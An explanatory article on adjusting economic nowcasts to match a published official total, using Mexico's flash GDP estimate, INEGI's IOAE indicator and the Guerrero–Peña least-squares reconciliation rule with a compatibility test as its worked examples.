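# Adjusting nowcasts to official totals: constrained forecasting when a benchmark figure is published

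## Nowcasts, official totals and the equations that link them

A nowcast is an estimate of a present or very recent value that no statistical office has yet published, such as last month's output or this year's growth in one region. Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013) note in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* that meteorologists used the word, a contraction of "now" and "forecasting", long before economists did. Economists need nowcasts because official statistics come late. The first US figure for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, appears about a month after the quarter ends. Until then, forecasters can use data that are already available, such as business surveys or factory output.

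Statistical offices often publish a total before its components, such as a quarterly figure before the figure for the quarter's last month, or a national figure before the regional ones. A forecaster nowcasting the months or regions then has an official total that the nowcasts should add up to but usually do not. An official total, or benchmark, is a published figure for an aggregate of the quantities being nowcast. Methods for making the nowcasts agree with it range from simple subtraction to adjusting whole probability distributions. The nowcasts are called "unrestricted" before the adjustment and "restricted" after it.

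The best-known nowcasts come from central banks. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), a paper that tests language models at nowcasting, names those of the New York Fed, the Atlanta Fed and the European Central Bank. On 25 November, the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) put US growth in the fourth quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 2.9%, with more than a month of the quarter left. These nowcasts estimate national totals, whereas the problem of agreeing with an official total arises in nowcasts of the parts that make it up.

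### Why totals come out before their parts

Surveys take different amounts of time to collect and process, so the latest available month varies from series to series. Forecasters call this the "ragged edge" of the data. A statistical office faces the same gaps and has to decide how long to wait. In *A Leading Indicator of Economic Activity*, a working paper from Spain's statistical office, García Carreira, López Fernández and Rodríguez Corrochano (2026) write that the earlier the office calculates a figure, the more of it the office has to estimate and the larger the later revisions are likely to be. They sort early estimates by timing. A forecast comes when few or no official data exist, a nowcast during the period or shortly after it, and a flash estimate some time after that. A flash estimate is an official figure for a total, and a fuller figure later replaces it.

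Mexico's statistical office, INEGI, publishes a flash estimate of quarterly GDP before it has complete data for all three months. According to its *Estimación Oportuna del Producto Interno Bruto Trimestral* (2026), the estimate uses surveys and administrative records for the first two months. For the third month, INEGI uses opinion surveys and whatever data have reached it within 28 days, and fills the remaining gaps with econometric models. Only 25% of the quarter's GDP is estimated in this way, somewhat less than one month's worth. A quarter is also easier to estimate accurately than a month, because a 1% error in September's output causes an error of only about a third of 1% in the quarter's. National totals are likewise easier to estimate than regional ones, since a sample of firms large enough to measure a nation may include very few firms in its smallest region.

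The dates below come from INEGI's *Calendario de difusión de información estadística y geográfica y de Interés Nacional* for 2026 and, for the last row, from the *Calendario* for the first half of 2027.

| Date | Release | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2026 | Nowcast of monthly economic activity | September |
| 23 October 2026 | Monthly index of economic activity | August |
| 30 October 2026 | Flash estimate of GDP | Third quarter |
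| 11 November 2026 | Monthly index of industrial activity | September |
| 23 November 2026 | Monthly index of economic activity | September |
| 23 November 2026 | Full estimate of quarterly GDP | Third quarter |
| 28 January 2027 | Quarterly index of activity by state | Third quarter |

Mexico's flash estimate for the third quarter was published on 30 October, 24 days before the official figure for September on 23 November. In between, the only figure for September as a whole was a nowcast. *La economía mexicana 'metió tercera'* (Quintana, 2026) reported it as annual growth of 3.7%. State figures take much longer, appearing 90 days after the flash estimate. The United States also publishes state figures after the national one. The *Release Schedule* of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, gives 29 October for the first estimate of third-quarter GDP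 and 23 December for GDP by state.

A total that comes out early may also change. *PIB de México crece 3.2% anual en el tercer trimestre de 2026* (Rodríguez, 2026) reported the flash estimate, and *El PIB crece 3.3% anual, con un 0.9% durante el tercer trimestre* (Na'a, 2026) reported the fuller estimate, which was 0.1 percentage points higher. The US figure changed much more, from 3.4% in BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) to 4.3% four weeks later in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026).

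### The restriction y = Cz

Let z be the column of values that the forecaster wants to know, y the official total, and C a matrix of known numbers that adds or averages the entries of z. The restriction is the equation

y = Cz.

Take the three months of a quarter first. Here z contains z₁, z₂ and z₃, the output of July, August and September, and

C = [1 1 1], so that y = z₁ + z₂ + z₃.

This is a temporal restriction because it links values from different periods. Suppose the nowcasts for the three months are 100, 101 and 102, which imply a quarterly total of 303. If the office publishes 306, the discrepancy, i.e. the official total minus the total that the unrestricted nowcasts imply, is 3.

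C is [1 1 1] for a flow such as output or sales, which accumulates over the quarter. If the quarterly figure is the average of three monthly index numbers, C is [1/3 1/3 1/3]. For what Bańbura and colleagues class as a stock variable, such as a price index, the quarterly value is that of the last month, so C is [0 0 1] and the quarterly figure gives no direct information about the first two months.

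For three regions that make up a nation, z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the outputs of the North, the Centre and the South in the same quarter. C is again [1 1 1], and y is national output. The restriction is now cross-sectional: it runs across units at one date. C needs more than one row as soon as there is more than one total. With three regions, two quarters and a national figure for each quarter, z has six entries and

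```
C = [ 1 1 1 0 0 0 ]
    [ 0 0 0 1 1 1 ]
```

where the first row adds up the regions in the first quarter and the second row does so in the next.

Every possible outcome has to satisfy these restrictions exactly, since the nation's output is by definition the sum of its regions' output. Published figures do not always satisfy them, however. INEGI seasonally adjusts the flash total independently of its components, so the adjusted components need not add up to the adjusted total even though the original figures do. US real GDP has a similar problem, because BEA links each period's prices to the last in a chain, and chained volumes do not add exactly. A forecaster therefore has to check that the published series satisfy the restrictions before writing down C.

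### The same restriction in growth rates

Most nowcasts are of growth, and growth rates do not add. They average, with weights. The increase in national output is the sum of the regional increases, and each region's increase is its growth rate times its output last year. Dividing everything by last year's national output gives

g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃,

where g is national growth, g₁ to g₃ are the regions' growth rates, and each w is that region's share of last year's national output. So C = [w₁ w₂ w₃]. The shares are last year's because growth is measured from last year's level.

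Suppose the North produced 50% of last year's output, the Centre 30% and the South 20%, and the nowcasts of their growth are 2%, 1% and 4%. The implied national growth is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.1%. A simple average would give 2.3%, because it weights the fast-growing South as heavily as the North. If the official figure is 2.4%, the discrepancy is 0.3 percentage points.

Last year's shares may not be available yet. INEGI is scheduled to publish its first estimate of 2025 state GDP on 7 December 2026, so for most of 2026 anyone nowcasting growth in Mexico's states has had to use older shares. The resulting error is small when shares change slowly, but using older shares makes C partly an estimate.

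The temporal case works the same way for growth on a year earlier: the quarter's annual growth is an average of the three months' annual growth, weighted by each month's share of the same quarter last year, which is close to a third. Growth from one period to the next is more awkward. A quarter's growth compares three months with the three before them, and the monthly changes that connect the two quarters overlap. Bańbura and colleagues give the usual approximation, in which monthly growth rates enter with the weights 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. In ordinary percentage units one also divides by three:

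g(quarter) ≈ (g₅ + 2g₄ + 3g₃ + 2g₂ + g₁) / 3,

where g₅ is growth in the quarter's last month and g₁ is growth four months earlier. (Leaving out the division, as they do, only rescales the unobserved monthly series.) Steady growth of 1% a month then gives 9/3 = 3% a quarter, as it should. Two of the five months belong to the previous quarter, so a quarterly growth figure is never purely about the months inside it. The formula is approximate because it replaces the ordinary average of three months' output with their geometric average, which keeps the equation linear.

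### Variance, covariance and the matrix Σ

The restriction requires the parts to add up to the official total. How a discrepancy should be divided among them depends on the likely size of each nowcast's error and on whether the errors are correlated.

The error of a nowcast is the true value minus the nowcast. If the errors average zero, their variance is the average squared error over many periods. A region whose nowcasts typically miss by half a percentage point has an error variance of about 0.25. The square root of the average squared error is the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE), the usual measure of accuracy for single-number nowcasts.

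The covariance of two errors is the average of their product, again assuming that each error averages zero. When two regions depend on the same industry and the forecaster misses a slump in it, both nowcasts are too high, and the covariance is positive. The covariance can also be negative, for example when shoppers move purchases from August to July and the forecaster does not notice, so that the July nowcast is too low and the August nowcast is too high.

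The error covariance matrix, Σ, is a square table of all these numbers. For the three regions it might look as follows, in squared percentage points:

| | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| **Centre** | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |
| **South** | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

The diagonal entries of the error covariance matrix are the variances. The South is the hardest region to nowcast, with a typical error of two points, compared with half a point in the North. The off-diagonal entries are the covariances. Errors in the North and the Centre tend to have the same sign, while errors in the South are unrelated to those in either region.

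Σ also determines how far the implied total is likely to be from the truth. With the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the variance of the national error is the sum of each variance times its squared weight, plus twice the North–Centre covariance times both weights. This is 0.0625 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.4025, which gives a typical error of about 0.63 points. A discrepancy of 0.3 would therefore not be unusual for these nowcasts.

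Forecasters can't observe Σ directly, so they estimate it from past errors or derive it from the model that produced the nowcasts. The number of distinct values they need grows quickly with the number of parts. Three regions require six, but Mexico's 32 states require 528, and ten years of quarterly nowcasts provide only 40 errors per state for estimating them.

### Consistency and accuracy

There are two easily confused reasons to impose a total. The first is consistency. A ministry that publishes regional growth rates beside a national one does not want readers to find that they disagree, and national accountants see making related figures agree as part of their job. Britain's Office for National Statistics, for example, publishes a monthly GDP figure about 40 days after the month ends. García Carreira and colleagues point out that it keeps this figure consistent with the quarterly accounts,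 although the two do not follow exactly the same method.

The second reason is that using an official total might make the nowcasts more accurate, because the total contains information that the nowcasts may lack.

Nowcasts are easy to make consistent with an official total, but consistent nowcasts can still be inaccurate. In the earlier example, the nowcasts were 2% for the North, 1% for the Centre and 4% for the South, and the official figure was 2.4%. If true growth was 2.6%, 1% and 4%, only the North's nowcast was wrong. Raising it to 2.6% satisfies the restriction and removes the error. Raising the South's to 5.5% also satisfies the restriction, but it leaves the North's error in place and adds a new one of 1.5 points. Infinitely many other adjustments would also produce 2.4%, and the official total alone is not enough to choose among them.

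Errors in the nowcasts can also cancel. If the true growth rates had been 3%, 1% and 1.5%, the nation would have grown by 2.1%, exactly as the nowcasts implied. The discrepancy would be zero and there would be nothing to adjust, even though the nowcast for the South would still be wrong by 2.5 points. A national figure determines only the weighted average of the regional growth rates, which can differ widely. BEA's figures for the second quarter of 2026 put national growth at 2.2%, with New York at 4.0% and West Virginia at −2.3%.

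### Targets, scenarios and expert forecasts

In the equation y = Cz, y can be any number someone chooses, such as a government's growth target, a bank's scenario in which output stagnates, or the average forecast of a panel of economists. The calculation is the same in each case, but the meaning of the result depends on which number is used.

An official total measures, however imperfectly, the quantities that z adds up to. If the measurement is sound and the nowcasts disagree with it, at least one nowcast is wrong. A target is what somebody wants to happen, so disagreement with it is no evidence that the nowcasts are wrong. Regional figures forced to match a target describe what the regions would have to do to meet it. Scenario figures are also conditional, so it makes little sense to score them against the eventual outcome unless their assumption came true.

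An expert forecast is closer to an official total, since it is meant to be accurate. But it has its own error, which may well be related to the errors in the nowcasts because the experts read the same surveys. The same caution applies to GDPNow's 2.9% for the fourth quarter. A regional forecaster could impose it today as the national figure, but that would only make the regional nowcasts consistent with another nowcast. A flash estimate is official and mostly measured, but part of it comes from models, and INEGI states that its own flash estimate is not meant to replace the full calculation.

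## Working out the last month from a quarterly total

An official total is easiest to use when only one of its parts is missing. Suppose a statistical office has published figures for the first two months of a quarter and then releases a flash estimate of the whole quarter. If the two published figures are held fixed, the third month is the quarterly total minus the first two months: z₃ = y − z₁ − z₂.

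Each quarter, Mexico's statistics agency, INEGI, publishes a flash estimate of quarterly GDP after it has released the first two months of its monthly index of economic activity, the IGAE. Anyone willing to treat the IGAE as monthly GDP can then work out the third month before INEGI publishes the official figure.

The calculation needs one extra step, because INEGI publishes the flash estimate as growth rates and not as a level. Corona, López-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Predictive Power of Mexico’s Timely Economic Activity Indicator*, give the formula in a footnote. Let x be the monthly index and Y the flash estimate of annual GDP growth, in per cent. For quarter t, whose last month is month 3t,

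x₃ₜ = (1 + Y/100)(x₃ₜ₋₁₂ + x₃ₜ₋₁₃ + x₃ₜ₋₁₄) − (x₃ₜ₋₁ + x₃ₜ₋₂).

The three months in the middle bracket are the same quarter of last year. Scaling their sum by the growth rate gives this year's total, and subtracting the two published months leaves the third. (The footnote sets x equal to a variable that elsewhere in the paper means monthly growth, but the formula works only for index levels.)

Suppose the index was 100, 101 and 102 in the three months of the quarter last year, a total of 303. If the flash estimate of annual growth for the quarter is 2%, this year's total is 303 × 1.02 = 309.06. The first two months of this year's quarter were 102.5 and 103.0, so the third must be 309.06 − 205.5 = 103.56. That is 1.5% higher than a year earlier and 0.5% higher than the month before.

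### Why an error in the quarter triples in the month

If growth is 1.9% instead of 2.0%, the total falls to 308.76 and the third month falls by 0.30 to 103.26. A 0.1% change in the quarterly total changes the third month by about 0.3%, because subtraction puts the whole difference into a month that is about a third of the quarter. A growth rate published as 2.0% could be anywhere from 1.95% to 2.05%, so rounding alone can move the implied month by up to 0.15 in either direction.

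INEGI starts its flash estimate from the published IGAE figures for the two months that the forecaster subtracts, according to a 2015 presentation on the website of SNIEG, Mexico's national system of statistical information. Subtracting them therefore roughly recovers INEGI's own early estimate of the third month. The flash estimate is accurate for the quarter largely because two thirds of the quarter was already known, and subtraction removes that part. If the 25% of the quarter's GDP that INEGI models falls entirely in the last month, models supply about three quarters of the implied figure for that month.

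Revisions to the published months also cause errors. El Economista's *Economía mexicana creció 0.6% mensual en agosto* (2026) reported INEGI's first figure for August growth as 0.6%, and its *Actividad económica de México cae 0.7% en septiembre* (2026) reported a revised figure of 0.4% a month later. In the worked example, if the total stays the same, lowering the second month from 103.0 to 102.8 raises the implied third month from 103.56 to 103.76, so growth between the two months rises from 0.5% to 0.9%.

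For Mexico the identity is also only approximate, because the IGAE covers 622 classes of activity and GDP covers 749. Corona, González-Farías and López-Pérez (2020), in *A nowcasting approach to generate timely estimates of Mexican economic activity*, put the IGAE's coverage at about 95% of the economy, and INEGI (2026) warns in its monthly bulletin that the two growth rates can differ. If the missing 5% grew two points faster than the rest, GDP would grow 0.1 points faster than the IGAE, and the implied month would be 0.3 points too high.

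### The implied month as a predictor

INEGI uses the implied month as one input to its Timely Economic Activity Indicator (IOAE) rather than publishing it as its estimate. The IOAE is an experimental nowcast of the IGAE that INEGI has published every month since October 2020. Each release covers the two months after the latest IGAE figure, so INEGI nowcasts every month twice. The first nowcast comes about three weeks after the month ends, according to INEGI's *Indicador Oportuno de la Actividad Económica (IOAE)* (2025), and the second comes a month later, a few days before the official figure. For the last month of a quarter, the flash estimate appears between the two nowcasts.

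Corona and colleagues list 27 series in the model, from vehicle production to card payments. INEGI takes each one as a level, a monthly growth rate or an annual growth rate, whichever correlates best with the IGAE. Industrial production has a correlation of 0.92 with monthly growth in the IGAE, and the short-term interest rate one of only −0.05. The model then assumes that a single unobserved factor, F, drives the series:

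Xₜ = PFₜ + εₜ,

where X holds the 27 series, P holds their loadings (how strongly each series moves with the factor) and ε is the movement peculiar to each series. INEGI estimates the factor with principal components, which find the weighted average that accounts for most of the series' joint movement. A Kalman filter, a method of updating estimates as data arrive, extends the factor to months for which some series are still missing. The last step is a regression of monthly IGAE growth on the factor,

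yₜ = α + βFₜ + eₜ,

and the factor's latest values then give the nowcasts.

The implied month, converted to monthly growth, enters X as one more series. It adds new information only in March, June, September and December. In other months it repeats the IGAE, which is why Corona and colleagues report its correlation with the IGAE as 1.000. That correlation does not measure how accurate the implied months are.

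Because the factor pools many series, the final nowcast need not equal the implied month. Suppose the implied month is 103.56, as before, but weak data elsewhere bring the nowcast down to 103.30. The quarter then adds up to 308.80, which is growth of 1.9% instead of the published 2%, and readers who add up the months will notice the mismatch. An exact restriction would prevent this, but with two months fixed, it determines the third completely, so the other 26 series have no influence. Even very weak industrial output, published a week after the flash estimate, could not change the nowcast. The nowcast would also take on the tripled error, any mistakes in the first two months and the difference in coverage between the IGAE and GDP.

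INEGI's choice is therefore sensible for accuracy, but the factor model is a crude way to carry it out. The model treats the implied month as a noisy indicator, like hotel occupancy, even though it comes from an accounting identity. It also gives the series the same loading every month, although the series has no error in two months out of three and a tripled error in the other. A forecaster could instead weight the implied month and the model's own nowcast by their likely errors, as least squares does, or impose the total with an allowance for error in the flash estimate.

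### September 2026

Vanguardia's *Se anticipa un crecimiento económico anual de 3.7% en septiembre* (2026) reported that the IOAE of 20 October put September's growth at 0.1% on the month and 3.7% on the year. The flash estimate followed on 30 October. On 11 November INEGI announced that industrial output had fallen by 1.4% in September, as El Economista's *Industria mexicana borra en septiembre avance de 5 meses previos* (2026) reported. El Economista's *Actividad económica habría caído en septiembre; en octubre habría crecido 0.2%* (2026) reported on 19 November that the next IOAE had cut September to −0.7% on the month and 3.1% on the year. The official figures, published four days later, were −0.7% and 3.0%. The revised nowcast was almost exactly right, but the flash estimate cannot account for all of the improvement, because INEGI also published the industrial figure between the two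 IOAE releases.

Gabriela Siller, head of analysis at the Mexican financial group Base, worked in the other direction, from the monthly nowcast to the quarter. El Economista quotes her calculation that the new September nowcast was consistent with third-quarter growth of 0.83%. The flash estimate was 0.9%, and she said the gap would imply a downward revision to the quarter. INEGI's full estimate was also 0.9%. An exact restriction would have closed the gap by raising September's growth by about 0.2 points, three times the 0.07-point gap, making an accurate nowcast less accurate. One month of rounded figures is weak evidence, but the gap probably came from revisions to earlier months or from the difference between the IGAE and GDP, rather than from an error in the September nowcast.

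### The real-time record

Corona and colleagues compare the nowcasts INEGI released from October 2020 to December 2024 with the IGAE figures now on its website. They use the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses regardless of sign. They report an error of 0.08 to 0.14 for the flash estimate, and the last row of the table shows three times that range.

| Estimate | Error in monthly growth (points) | Error in annual growth (points) |
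|---|---|---|
| IOAE, one month ahead | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| IOAE, two months ahead | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Month implied by the flash estimate (error tripled) | 0.24–0.42 | 0.24–0.42 |

"One month ahead" means one month after the latest IGAE figure, which is when the flash estimate can help. In INEGI's June slides (2026), the annual record starts in August 2020 and the monthly record in May 2021, so only the annual column includes errors from the first months of recovery from the pandemic.

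Corona and colleagues do not specify whether their error range for the flash estimate refers to annual or quarterly growth, which one has to know before tripling the error. The 2015 presentation on SNIEG's site gives an average gap of 0.13 points between the flash and full estimates of annual growth over seven quarters, which fits the upper end of their range. Quarterly growth seems to have errors of a similar size. The January 2026 edition of INEGI's *Estimación Oportuna del Producto Interno Bruto Trimestral (EOPIBT)* (2026) put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 0.8%. By July that figure was 0.7%, and INEGI's flash estimate of −0.8% for the first quarter of 2026 had become −0.6%.

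The growth figure is probably annual, but an error in the quarter triples in the implied month either way. If earlier figures stay the same, a quarter's level that is 0.1% too low makes both its annual and its quarterly growth about 0.1 percentage points too low. The implied figure for the last month is then about 0.3 points too low on either measure, so the last row of the table has the same range in both columns.

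On these numbers, the implied month looks clearly better than the IOAE for annual growth and about as good for monthly growth. But the comparison makes the implied month look more accurate than it is, because tripling the flash estimate's error leaves out revisions to the first two months and the difference in coverage. Corona and colleagues also say the flash estimate's errors are "as low as" 0.08 to 0.14, so that range may not be typical. INEGI simulated four of the seven quarters in the 2015 record afterwards. In the three it calculated in real time, the flash estimate was 0.2 points too low each time, which would have made the implied months about 0.6 points too low.

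The IOAE's averages cover all months, including the two in three, such as January 2026, for which no flash estimate arrives in time. On 20 March, more than a month before the flash estimate for the quarter, INEGI's *Indicador Oportuno de la Actividad Económica (IOAE)* (2026) put January's annual growth at 1.9%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 3.1%. The outcome was 0.5% (México, ¿cómo vamos?, 2026).

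### How much the flash estimate contributes

Corona and colleagues write that adding the flash estimate can improve nowcasts one month ahead, but they do not run the model with and without it. The real-time record cannot show whether it does, because INEGI changed the model over time. SNIEG's 2020 presentation for the indicator's launch, *Indicador Oportuno de la Actividad Económica (IOAE)*, does not list the flash estimate among the predictors. A year later INEGI (2021) added two series on electronic payments.

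A second exercise by Corona and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. It reruns the current method on past data, using only what was available at each date. Excluding March to June 2020, the mean absolute error in monthly growth is 0.520 one month ahead and 0.526 two months ahead. The flash estimate, industrial production and foreign trade are available only one month ahead, so if the model made good use of them, the two errors should differ by more.

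LASSO, a regression that discards weak predictors, did slightly better than the IOAE one month ahead, though the difference could be due to chance. Corona and colleagues suggest that LASSO benefits from relying on a few very timely series, including the flash estimate when there is one. If so, pooling 27 series in one factor may give the implied month too little weight. A direct test would compare the IOAE with and without the flash estimate in quarter-ending months only. The exercise has 24 such months out of 73, which may be too few to detect a modest gain.

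## The least-squares rule for adjusting nowcasts to a known total

Subtraction works when only one part of a total is missing. When two or more are missing, the least-squares rule divides the discrepancy according to how large each nowcast's error is likely to be and how the errors move together. Guerrero and Peña (2000), in *Linear Combination of Restrictions and Forecasts in Time Series Analysis*, give the rule in its general form. If ẑ is the column of unrestricted nowcasts and z* the column of restricted ones,

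z* = ẑ + ΣC′(CΣC′)⁻¹(y − Cẑ).

The last bracket is the discrepancy. C′ is C with its rows and columns swapped, and ⁻¹ marks a matrix inverse. For a single total, applying the inverse is ordinary division.

Víctor Guerrero, a Mexican statistician, arrived at the rule in 1989, when he had to forecast the monthly financing granted by Mexico's banks and already knew the total for the year. Guerrero (2002) reports in *Pronósticos con restricciones en series de tiempo univariadas* that Trabelsi and Hillmer independently arrived at the same formula, also in 1989. These works are about forecasts, but the algebra is the same for existing values that have not yet been published.

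### Deriving the rule

Let e = z − ẑ be the errors of the unrestricted nowcasts. Because y = Cz, the discrepancy is

y − Cẑ = C(z − ẑ) = Ce.

The discrepancy is therefore the sum of the nowcast errors, weighted by the entries of C. The forecaster observes this sum and wants to infer the separate errors.

Guerrero and Peña start from any linear combination of y and ẑ. They require it to return the true values whenever the nowcasts contain no error, which leaves only adjustments of the form z* = ẑ + A(y − Cẑ), where A is a matrix of weights. The error that remains after such an adjustment is

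z − z* = e − ACe = (I − AC)e,

where I is the identity matrix, and its covariance matrix is (I − AC)Σ(I − AC)′. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives

A = ΣC′(CΣC′)⁻¹.

A second argument confirms that this is the minimum. Replace A with A + D, where D is any other matrix of the same size. The covariance matrix of the remaining errors is then

Σ − ΣC′(CΣC′)⁻¹CΣ + D(CΣC′)D′.

The last term behaves like a square and cannot lower the error variance of any nowcast, so the best choice is D = 0. The error covariance matrix of the restricted nowcasts is therefore

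Γ = Σ − ΣC′(CΣC′)⁻¹CΣ.

ΣC′ contains the covariance of each nowcast's error with the discrepancy, and CΣC′ is the variance of the discrepancy. Dividing a covariance by a variance gives a regression slope, so for a single total each weight is the expected error in that nowcast per point of discrepancy. The restricted nowcasts add up to the total because CA = I, and hence Cz* = y.

The result assumes that the nowcast errors average zero, so Guerrero and Peña recommend removing any known bias before applying the rule. The forecaster must also know Σ, because a wrong Σ gives wrong weights and can make some nowcasts worse. The totals must be exact, and none may be implied by the others. If the errors are normally distributed, the rule is the best possible adjustment; otherwise, it is the best linear one.

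Under these assumptions, no restricted nowcast has a larger error variance than the unrestricted one it replaces. But the formula for Γ does not include the discrepancy, so a forecaster would calculate the same error variances whether the nowcasts missed the total widely or matched it exactly. The size of the discrepancy therefore needs a separate test.

### Which nowcasts move most

In the three-region example from the first section, the regions' shares of last year's output were 50%, 30% and 20%, and official national growth was 0.3 points above the figure their nowcasts implied. The North's error has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of 0.30 with the Centre's, so its covariance with the discrepancy is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.215. Dividing this by the variance of the discrepancy, 0.4025, gives a weight of 0.53, so the North's nowcast rises by 0.53 × 0.3 = 0.16 points.

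| | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted nowcast (%) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Covariance with the discrepancy | 0.215 | 0.450 | 0.800 |
| Weight | 0.53 | 1.12 | 1.99 |
| Restricted nowcast (%) | 2.16 | 1.34 | 4.60 |
| Restricted nowcast if errors were uncorrelated (%) | 2.12 | 1.29 | 4.77 |
| Error variance before | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Error variance after | 0.14 | 0.50 | 2.41 |

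The weights exceed one for the Centre and the South because a nowcast for a region with a small share of output needs a large adjustment to shift the national figure. The South's nowcast is adjusted most because it is by far the least certain, but the adjustment is smaller than it would be if all three errors were independent. The nowcasts for the North and the Centre tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the two regions make up 80% of output, so a shared error there is a plausible cause of the discrepancy. The rule therefore shifts part of the adjustment from the South to them.

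A negative covariance between errors can move a nowcast in the opposite direction from the total. Suppose the error variances for July and August sales are 1 and 4 and their covariance is −1.5. July's covariance with the two-month total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, August's is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and the total's error variance is 2. If the official total is 2 higher than the sum of the nowcasts, August rises by 2.5 and July falls by 0.5. July falls because the gap probably came from August, and when August's nowcast is too low, July's is usually too high.

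Something similar happened when Guerrero imposed the Mexican government's growth target for 2001 on a model of quarterly GDP. The target was 4.5% and the model predicted 6.0%, both measured from the fourth quarter of 2000 to the fourth quarter of 2001. He had no figure for either quarter yet, so the rule could adjust both forecasts. It lowered the first by 0.3% and the second by 1.5%, although raising the first would also have reduced the growth between them. In his model a shock's effect on GDP is 17% larger a year later, so unexpectedly slow growth over the year is mild evidence that the starting quarter was weak too.

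Working out the last month of a quarter by subtraction is a special case of the rule. If the first two months are certain, their variances and covariances are zero and the third month takes the whole discrepancy. Guerrero and Peña allow such zeros in Σ as long as CΣC′ is invertible. A forecaster who expects revisions can instead give the published months small variances. In the earlier example, the nowcast for the third month was 103.30 and the total implied 103.56. With variances of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.25 and zero covariances, the third month takes 76% of the discrepancy and rises to 103.50, while the other two rise by 0.03 each.

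### A quarterly series with a known annual total

Guerrero and Peña illustrate the rule with a simulated quarterly series in which each value is half the previous one plus a random shock:

zₜ = 0.5zₜ₋₁ + aₜ.

The shocks a are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The last observed value is 0.37, and the next four quarters must add up to 3. Halving 0.37 repeatedly gives unrestricted forecasts of 0.185, 0.093, 0.046 and 0.023. They total 0.347, so the discrepancy is 2.653.

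The model also supplies Σ. The first quarter's error is its own shock, a₁. The second quarter's is a₂ + 0.5a₁, because half of the first shock carries over, and the third quarter's is a₃ + 0.5a₂ + 0.25a₁. Multiplying out these errors and averaging gives

```
    [ 1.000  0.500  0.250  0.125 ]
Σ = [ 0.500  1.250  0.625  0.313 ]
    [ 0.250  0.625  1.313  0.656 ]
    [ 0.125  0.313  0.656  1.328 ]
```

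All ten distinct entries of Σ come from two numbers, the coefficient 0.5 and the shock variance 1. Deriving Σ from a model avoids estimating every entry from past errors, but the entries are only as accurate as the model.

Since C = [1 1 1 1], each quarter's covariance with the total is the sum of its row in Σ. These covariances are 1.875, 2.688, 2.844 and 2.422, and they add up to 9.828, the variance of the annual total. Dividing each covariance by this variance gives the quarter's weight.

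| Quarter | Unrestricted forecast | Weight | Restricted forecast | Error variance before | Error variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.191 | 0.691 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.093 | 0.274 | 0.818 | 1.25 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.289 | 0.814 | 1.31 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.246 | 0.677 | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| Year | 0.347 | 1.000 | 3.000 | | |

The fourth quarter has the largest error variance, but the third receives the largest share of the discrepancy because its errors are strongly correlated with those of both its neighbours. The first quarter receives the smallest share because it is the easiest to forecast. If shocks did not carry over from one quarter to the next, the errors would have equal variances and no covariances, and each quarter would receive an equal share.

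The variances in the last column are recalculated because the printed matrices contain mistakes. Guerrero and Peña print 0.016 for the covariance between the second and fourth quarters, which should be 0.3125. They also give those quarters restricted variances of 0.596 and 0.805, which should be 0.515 and 0.731. Summing the rows of Γ is an easy way to spot such mistakes. The restricted forecasts add up to the true total, so their errors must cancel and every row must sum to zero, but the third row of the printed matrix sums to 0.592. The mistakes don't affect the weights or forecasts, and the second and third quarters still gain most from the total, as Guerrero and Peña conclude.

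Adjusting to the known total improves the estimates of quarterly levels much more than the estimates of changes between quarters. The variance of the error in the change from the second quarter to the fourth is 1.953 before the adjustment and 1.946 after it. The annual figure shows that the year as a whole was stronger than expected, but it contains almost no information about whether output rose or fell within the year.

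In a longer simulation, Guerrero and Peña generate twelve quarters from the same model, then use the rule to reconstruct them from the three annual totals alone. They describe the results as close to the true values. On their printed figures the RMSFE is 0.86, compared with 1.45 for a forecast of zero in every quarter, so using the totals reduces the typical error by about 40%. But individual quarters can still be far off. In the third year the true values were −1.84, −1.89, 1.33 and 0.53, and the reconstructed ones are −0.88, −0.51, −0.33 and −0.16. These have the correct total but stay negative in the last two quarters, when the true values were positive.

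The rule also covers updating forecasts with a new observation and filling gaps in a series. A newly published month is a "total" with a single part. If the first quarter in the worked example came in one point above its forecast, C would be [1 0 0 0], and the rule would raise the next three quarters by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, exactly as the model's ordinary updating formula does. The Kalman filter applies the same step recursively, one period at a time. A gap can be filled by forecasting across it and then requiring the forecasts for later periods to match the observations. For a series with a coefficient of 0.5, the estimate of a missing value is 0.4 times the sum of its two neighbours.

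### Testing whether the total fits the nowcasts

The rule will reconcile any nowcasts with any total, however far apart they are. Guerrero and Peña therefore pair it with a compatibility test, which the 1989 work introduced. The test statistic is

K = (y − Cẑ)′(CΣC′)⁻¹(y − Cẑ).

With one total, K is the squared discrepancy divided by its variance. If the nowcast errors are normally distributed and the model is right, K follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of totals. This is the distribution of a sum of m independent squared standard normal variables. For one total, K then exceeds 2.71 by chance in 10% of cases and 3.84 in 5%.

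In the worked example, K is 2.653² / 9.828 = 0.72. A correct model would produce a discrepancy at least this large about 40% of the time, so the total of 3 gives no reason to doubt the forecasts. For the three regions, K is 0.3² / 0.4025 = 0.22, which is also unremarkable.

A total of 5 would have given K = 2.20, which is not significant even at the 10% level. Guerrero and Peña report K = 3.25 for that total, which would be significant at 10%, but 3.25 is the value for a total of 6.

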